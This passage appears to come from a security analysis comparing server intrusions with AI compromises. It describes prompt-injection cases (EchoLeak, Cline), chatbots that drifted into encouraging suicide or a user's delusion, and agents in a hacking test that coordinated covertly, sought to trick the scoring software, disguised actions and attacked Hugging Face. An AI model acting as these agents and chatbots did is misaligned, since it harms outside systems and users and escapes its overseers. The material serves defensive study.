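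Christiano's suggested method, meta-execution, divides the work among many copies of a model so that no copy sees the whole input. Suppose a model fails whenever it reads a certain unusual phrase. One copy could see only the first word, another only the second, and others would work with descriptions of how the words fit together. The attacker then has to construct an input that causes the copies to produce the phrase among themselves, instead of sending it directly. The copies can make this harder by choosing their words partly at random. Christiano accepts that the method can't help if the phrase is common.

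A persuasive but false argument is harder to handle because its danger doesn't depend on particular words. The copies could examine it in the abstract, for example by asking whether one statement follows from two others. But Christiano considered an argument that convinces a model and remains convincing when the model reviews how it was convinced, and at every further level of review. If a false argument like this exists, repeated amplification can't make finding a bad input any harder than finding that argument. He had trouble thinking of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that an argument that passed every review should count as a flaw.

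Some judgments may also be too basic to break into smaller ones. If people answer such a question by instinct and get it wrong, an attacker could build a case that depends on it.

Christiano's main doubt was whether meta-execution could work while keeping the system aligned with what people want. Even if it could, he expected it to be hard to tell whether it had improved security. He later added that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible. The proposal also addresses only weaknesses that a model inherits from the human judgment it imitates. Training can introduce new ones, which would need a separate solution. One reader objected that the method amounts to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, which wouldn't necessarily behave well as a whole.

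AgentSys partly resembles this idea, because its main agent never reads the raw document, but each worker still reads a tool's whole output. The automated search for attacks on it measures roughly what Christiano cared about. Refining the attacks raised their success rate from 0.8% to 2.1%, which helped the attacker far less than attacking the undefended agent would have. Wen and colleagues don't report how the rate would change with a much longer search.

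Making the search harder slows down even an attacker who prepares on a rented copy of the model. But one success may be enough, because the document he finds keeps working until the system changes. If the company regularly switched to versions on which old attacks failed, he would have to start a new search each time. A limit on corruption per period would then make sense again, with periods measured between versions instead of between resets. At the transfer rates in the public competition, though, many of his old documents would still work.

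## Records of real incidents, in servers and in AI systems

One malformed request can compromise a server as abruptly as a hostile email compromises a model. This weakens the argument that AI needs a different kind of protection than servers do, because that argument depends on attackers taking over servers slowly. The slow part, if there is one, is the campaign after the compromise, when the intruder steals passwords, moves to other machines and finds what he wants.

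### How long a server campaign takes

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they compromised, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. CrowdStrike calls this delay the breakout time and says attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

Castro and Liskov's test services had windows of vulnerability between 1.5 and 10.5 minutes. An attacker who needed 29 minutes to reach a second replica would have been too slow for any of them, but 27 seconds would have been fast enough. Against hourly resets, even the average attacker would often succeed. The comparison is rough, because the second machine in a real intrusion is rarely a replica of the first. The average also leaves out intruders who never got past the first machine, since they have no breakout time.

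Criminal groups often divide the work, with one breaking in and another using the access. The median time between the break-in and the handoff to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Because 22 seconds is too short to negotiate a sale, the groups presumably arranged most handoffs beforehand.

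Intruders can also stay for a long time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the global median dwell time, the period between a break-in and its discovery, at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The figure is based on more than 500,000 hours of the company's own investigations in 2025. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the rise to a group of long, stealthy intrusions among that year's cases, so the median could rise even if each type of attacker behaved as before. It also excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered yet.

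Dwell time measures how long intruders persist, and a median of two weeks is a good reason to restore machines without waiting for an alarm. Hourly restores would run 336 times in that period. But some of these intruders hide in edge devices, such as the equipment that connects a company's network to the internet. These devices often have no monitoring software, and restoring the servers would not remove intruders from them.

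Ransomware groups increasingly also attack the systems used for recovery, including backups, identity management services and the software that controls virtual machines. Castro and Liskov's design relies on hardware that a remote attacker can't alter, but many companies restore their machines with ordinary software on the same network. An intruder who reaches that software can stop the resets or corrupt the clean copies.

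### Constant risk and a ten-minute epidemic

These industry figures start once the attacker is inside. *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) covers how attackers get in, using experiments in which students attacked a university computer system. It divides the process into three phases: attackers rarely succeed while they are learning, succeed much more often while they work through standard methods, and succeed less often again when those run out and they have to invent new ones.

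In the middle phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as they would under a constant hazard. This supports Brandão and Bessani's model, at least for attackers who already know the standard methods. The breaches therefore looked like sudden events rather than the result of gradual wear. The attackers were students working on a system from the 1990s, so the shape of the distribution is more likely to apply to current attacks than the measured times are.

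The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows how fast compromise can spread when servers share a flaw. Slammer copied itself between machines running Microsoft's SQL Server database software, and it fitted in a single 404-byte network packet. Each infected server immediately began sending copies to random addresses. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003), the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

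The servers were compromised one after another. But four replicas running the vulnerable software would probably all have been compromised within a few minutes, so no realistic reset schedule would have kept them within a fault bound of one.

Slammer existed only in a machine's working memory, so a restart removed it completely but left the server vulnerable. Around the peak, infected machines were sending more than 55 million packets a second across about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses. If the packets had been spread evenly, each address would have received one about every 78 seconds. The lasting remedy was a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. Replicas running different database software would also have been immune.

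Servers can therefore fail in the way people fear AI components will. A single message can compromise every server that shares a weakness, and a server that is reset can be reinfected soon afterward. Proactive recovery does not protect against Slammer, but it remains useful against the many intruders who need half an hour or a week to reach the next machine.

### One email to Copilot

The best-documented case of a widely used AI system being compromised in a single step is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with the company's own documents, and its answer would then leak confidential details to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

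This exploit was a demonstration by researchers on a product in real use, although *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Aim Labs, a security research group, built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in May. Both made it public on June 11. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against a victim. *CVE-2025-32711* (GCVE, 2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, includes a June 14 assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The assessment lists exploitation as "none", but rates the attack as automatable and its technical impact as total.

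EchoLeak confirms that one input can make a deployed assistant act against its user, as laboratory tests had suggested, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The attack also took preparation. Aim Labs had to find ways to get the email past a filter designed to catch prompt injections, and the leaked data past two more safeguards, before it had a message that worked in one step.

Starting a new conversation wouldn't have removed the threat, because the hostile text was in the mailbox, where Copilot could find it again. The same email could have gone to a thousand employees at once, but each employee's Copilot would have leaked data only after that employee asked a question that brought up the email. The compromises might therefore have been spread over days, even though each took one step.

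### An attack that began with an issue title

In February 2026, an unknown attacker used prompt injection against Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool. Cline used an agent powered by Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports that users posted on GitHub. According to the AI Incident Database, the attacker reportedly manipulated this agent, then used a weakness in Cline's automated build system to get the credentials for publishing new versions of the tool. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a newsletter article about the incident, traces the entry point to the title of a single problem report.

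On February 17, someone used one of these credentials to publish an unauthorized version. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, and the company had replaced it by 11:23 a.m. The only change was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline stresses that the version delivered no malicious code, but LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a point from the security blog grith.ai that OpenClaw has full access to the system it runs on.

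The number in that title is an estimate of downloads. One machine can download a package several times, so fewer than 4,000 machines may have been affected. The times in such accounts also need checking. The newsletter gives 12:18 a.m. Eastern time for Cline's warning to users, about six hours before the release that the warning was about. The correct time is probably 12:18 p.m.

The agent was compromised in one step, but the full attack resembles an ordinary server campaign. The attacker moved from the agent to the build system, then to a credential, then to thousands of installations over eight hours. Resetting the agent after every report would have cleared the hostile title from its context but left the credential valid, as it still was on February 17. Revoking the credential earlier would have stopped the release, whatever state the agent was in.

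The attacker may not have needed to search much either. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had published a description of the flaw on February 9, after Cline failed to respond to his private report. According to the newsletter, the attacker may have found it there. If so, Khan had already done the hardest part of the work, and the attacker had eight days to use his description.

Attackers have had other targets besides Cline. CrowdStrike says they injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations. It gives no figure for failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate to compare with those from the benchmarks. The organizations CrowdStrike observes may also differ from those it doesn't.

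### Conversations that went wrong slowly

Most recorded cases of gradual onset involve chatbots and distressed or deluded users rather than attackers. The first well-known cases came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke it into answering in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended.

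Microsoft responded by limiting each session to five turns, after which the user had to start again with an empty context. Within days it relaxed the limit to six turns, and later to more. This is a rare example of a company using forced resets against drift in a product with millions of users. But Microsoft didn't publish failure rates by turn, so its decision doesn't establish that the risk of failure per turn rose as a session went on. Even if that risk had been constant, most of the trouble would have occurred in the longest sessions.

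OpenAI made a more direct claim in its August 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline when the user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long period, it gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

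OpenAI's statement describes a rising hazard, and the company has the most data on such conversations. The statement is more credible because it was an admission against the company's interest. But OpenAI gave no rates, and people in a crisis may talk for longer and raise harder subjects. A comparison of long and short conversations would have to separate the effect of length from the effects of who is talking and what they discuss.

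On the same day, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT at first helped him with schoolwork and over several months came to encourage his plans for suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A court will have to decide what caused his death. A record with many correct responses and some terrible ones could come from safeguards that weakened gradually or from safeguards that had a small chance of failing each time.

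Hill and Freedman, in the *New York Times* article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025), analyzed the full transcript of a three-week conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness. It began with a question about pi. After about 300 hours of conversation, Brooks believed he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He had asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him.

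Brooks escaped the delusion after describing his theory to Google's Gemini in a new conversation. Gemini put the chance that the theory was true close to zero. When the reporters later gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original transcript to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had.

So a model that judged the theory correctly from an empty context went along with it when it inherited the conversation. This matches the laboratory finding that some agents adopt the drift of a predecessor whose history they read. It suggests that the fault was largely in the context and that a reset could have removed it. But resetting the chatbot wouldn't have changed what Brooks believed, and he could have argued a fresh copy into the same position. This case is also only one conversation, which became known because it went so badly.

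In October 2025, OpenAI reported progress, estimating that its latest model stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations the company had selected for their difficulty. The meaning of that figure depends on whether it counts conversations or replies. If 5% of whole conversations fail, the problem is fairly small for such hard cases. If 5% of replies fail independently, about 64% of conversations with 20 sensitive replies contain at least one failure.

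Nobody outside the developers can check such figures against ordinary use, because there is no public count of the long conversations that went well. Lawsuits and newspapers cover only the failures. Without the total number of long conversations, a thousand published failures would be consistent with a high or a tiny risk, and with a hazard that rises, falls or stays the same.

### Seven hundred agents and one target

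The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the largest recorded case of compromise spreading among AI components. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent worked alone in an isolated environment and had to capture hidden data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw in a program.

Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but they could all install software from the same internal repository. On July 8, one agent discovered that it could leave messages there in folder names, which it used to ask for help with an impossible task.

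*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organization METR, traces what followed. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on this board, and after six hours 76 had. About 1,200 eventually took part. They wanted to trick the software that scored the test, and some thought Hugging Face might hold clues to how it worked. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

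OpenAI attributes these agents' actions to their own attempts to complete the test and to messages from other agents that drew them away from their assigned goals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents were running with reduced safeguards. Although no outside attacker had corrupted them, they still count as compromised in the sense used here, because they failed at their task in a harmful way.

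### Together or one after another

The agents joined the attack one after another, most of them within a single day. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. At about 04:40 UTC the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal its files. A second agent reproduced the trick and posted it.

About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before participation began to climb steeply at about 06:00. The most agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00. In the afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board since well before the attack joined. The overall figure of 700 out of 1,200 understates how readily agents joined, because it includes agents that weren't active at the right time.

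Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. If no others joined in that hour, one joined about every 36 seconds. That is far from simultaneous, but too fast for a fault bound to hold if repairs are slow. A group of 533 replicas could tolerate 177 faulty ones. If a fifth of the group were already involved, 71 more would exceed that bound, which would take about 43 minutes at the peak rate.

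Onset was gradual for the group as a whole but close to a single step for the agents that arrived last. Early agents had usually struggled with their tasks for hours before looking for help, and spent days on other schemes before turning to Hugging Face. Agents that reached the board during the attack joined almost at once, because others had already found the credentials, tested the method and divided up the work, and newcomers only had to read about it.

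OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when allowed to reason for longer. This finding has the same ambiguity as the claim about long conversations, since an agent that works longer has more chances to find the board. But OpenAI also says that agents often turned to more forbidden methods as they went on, which would be a real increase.

This was a common-mode failure with two shared causes. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also all read the same board. Almost all of the 100 agents from the peak hour wanted information about the scoring software, and only 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labor. The message that spread appealed to agents mainly because so many of them had the same problem.

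The agents' own judgment did little to stop the attack. Many recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part for that reason, and another that took part but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

Isolation did much more to keep agents from joining. At most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents joined, since most never found the board. OpenAI's standard instructions might have helped too. In the company's preliminary tests, agents with the instructions and tools of its public products were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym.

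The investigators had to estimate the timeline because the transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. They checked their method against 20 exact times. The estimates are good enough to distinguish a wave lasting hours from a single instant, but not to put individual agents in a reliable order. Agents had also disguised actions in at least 7% of the transcripts, though as far as the investigators could see, they did so only in small tests.

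The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, did most of the analysis. They couldn't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also controlled what they could examine and publish. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. The formal period began on June 26, but nearly all the data they saw came from those seven days.

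Their investigation therefore did not cover how the behavior first arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to establish whether such behavior emerged suddenly and which training runs reinforced it. OpenAI's own answer suggests that the weights changed gradually. During one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

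### Resets during the incident

The agents went through several resets, none of which OpenAI had designed to stop an attack of this kind. The most drastic reset came before the attack. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the repository since May, and in late June some of them gained administrator control of it. After the repository crashed on July 4, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. The new test began on the evening of July 7, and within about 20 hours, by 17:00 UTC on July 8, agents were communicating through the repository again.

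OpenAI's account of the training explains why cleaning the repository achieved so little. During part of the research model's training, agents could use an improvised message board, and training rewarded them for doing so. Cleaning the repository did not change the model's weights, so new agents were still inclined to look for a message board.

Individual agents went through smaller resets during the test, when their working environments crashed and restarted. Each reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, so agents started saving their notes there to recover them later. Two large waves of these resets came late on July 10 and early on July 11, hours before most of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI withheld the number of resets, so it isn't possible to say whether agents that had just restarted joined later than the others.

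On July 12, at about 01:30, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Activity on the board fell steeply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The investigators don't know why so many stopped, but the stoppage had more effect than any of the resets, probably because those agents didn't come back.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material from the earlier break-in still in the repository and used it to make themselves administrators again. That day's activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in the attack, 11 days after the board had appeared. OpenAI then removed the repository from the agents' environment altogether, and by July 25 it had stopped all use of the research model.
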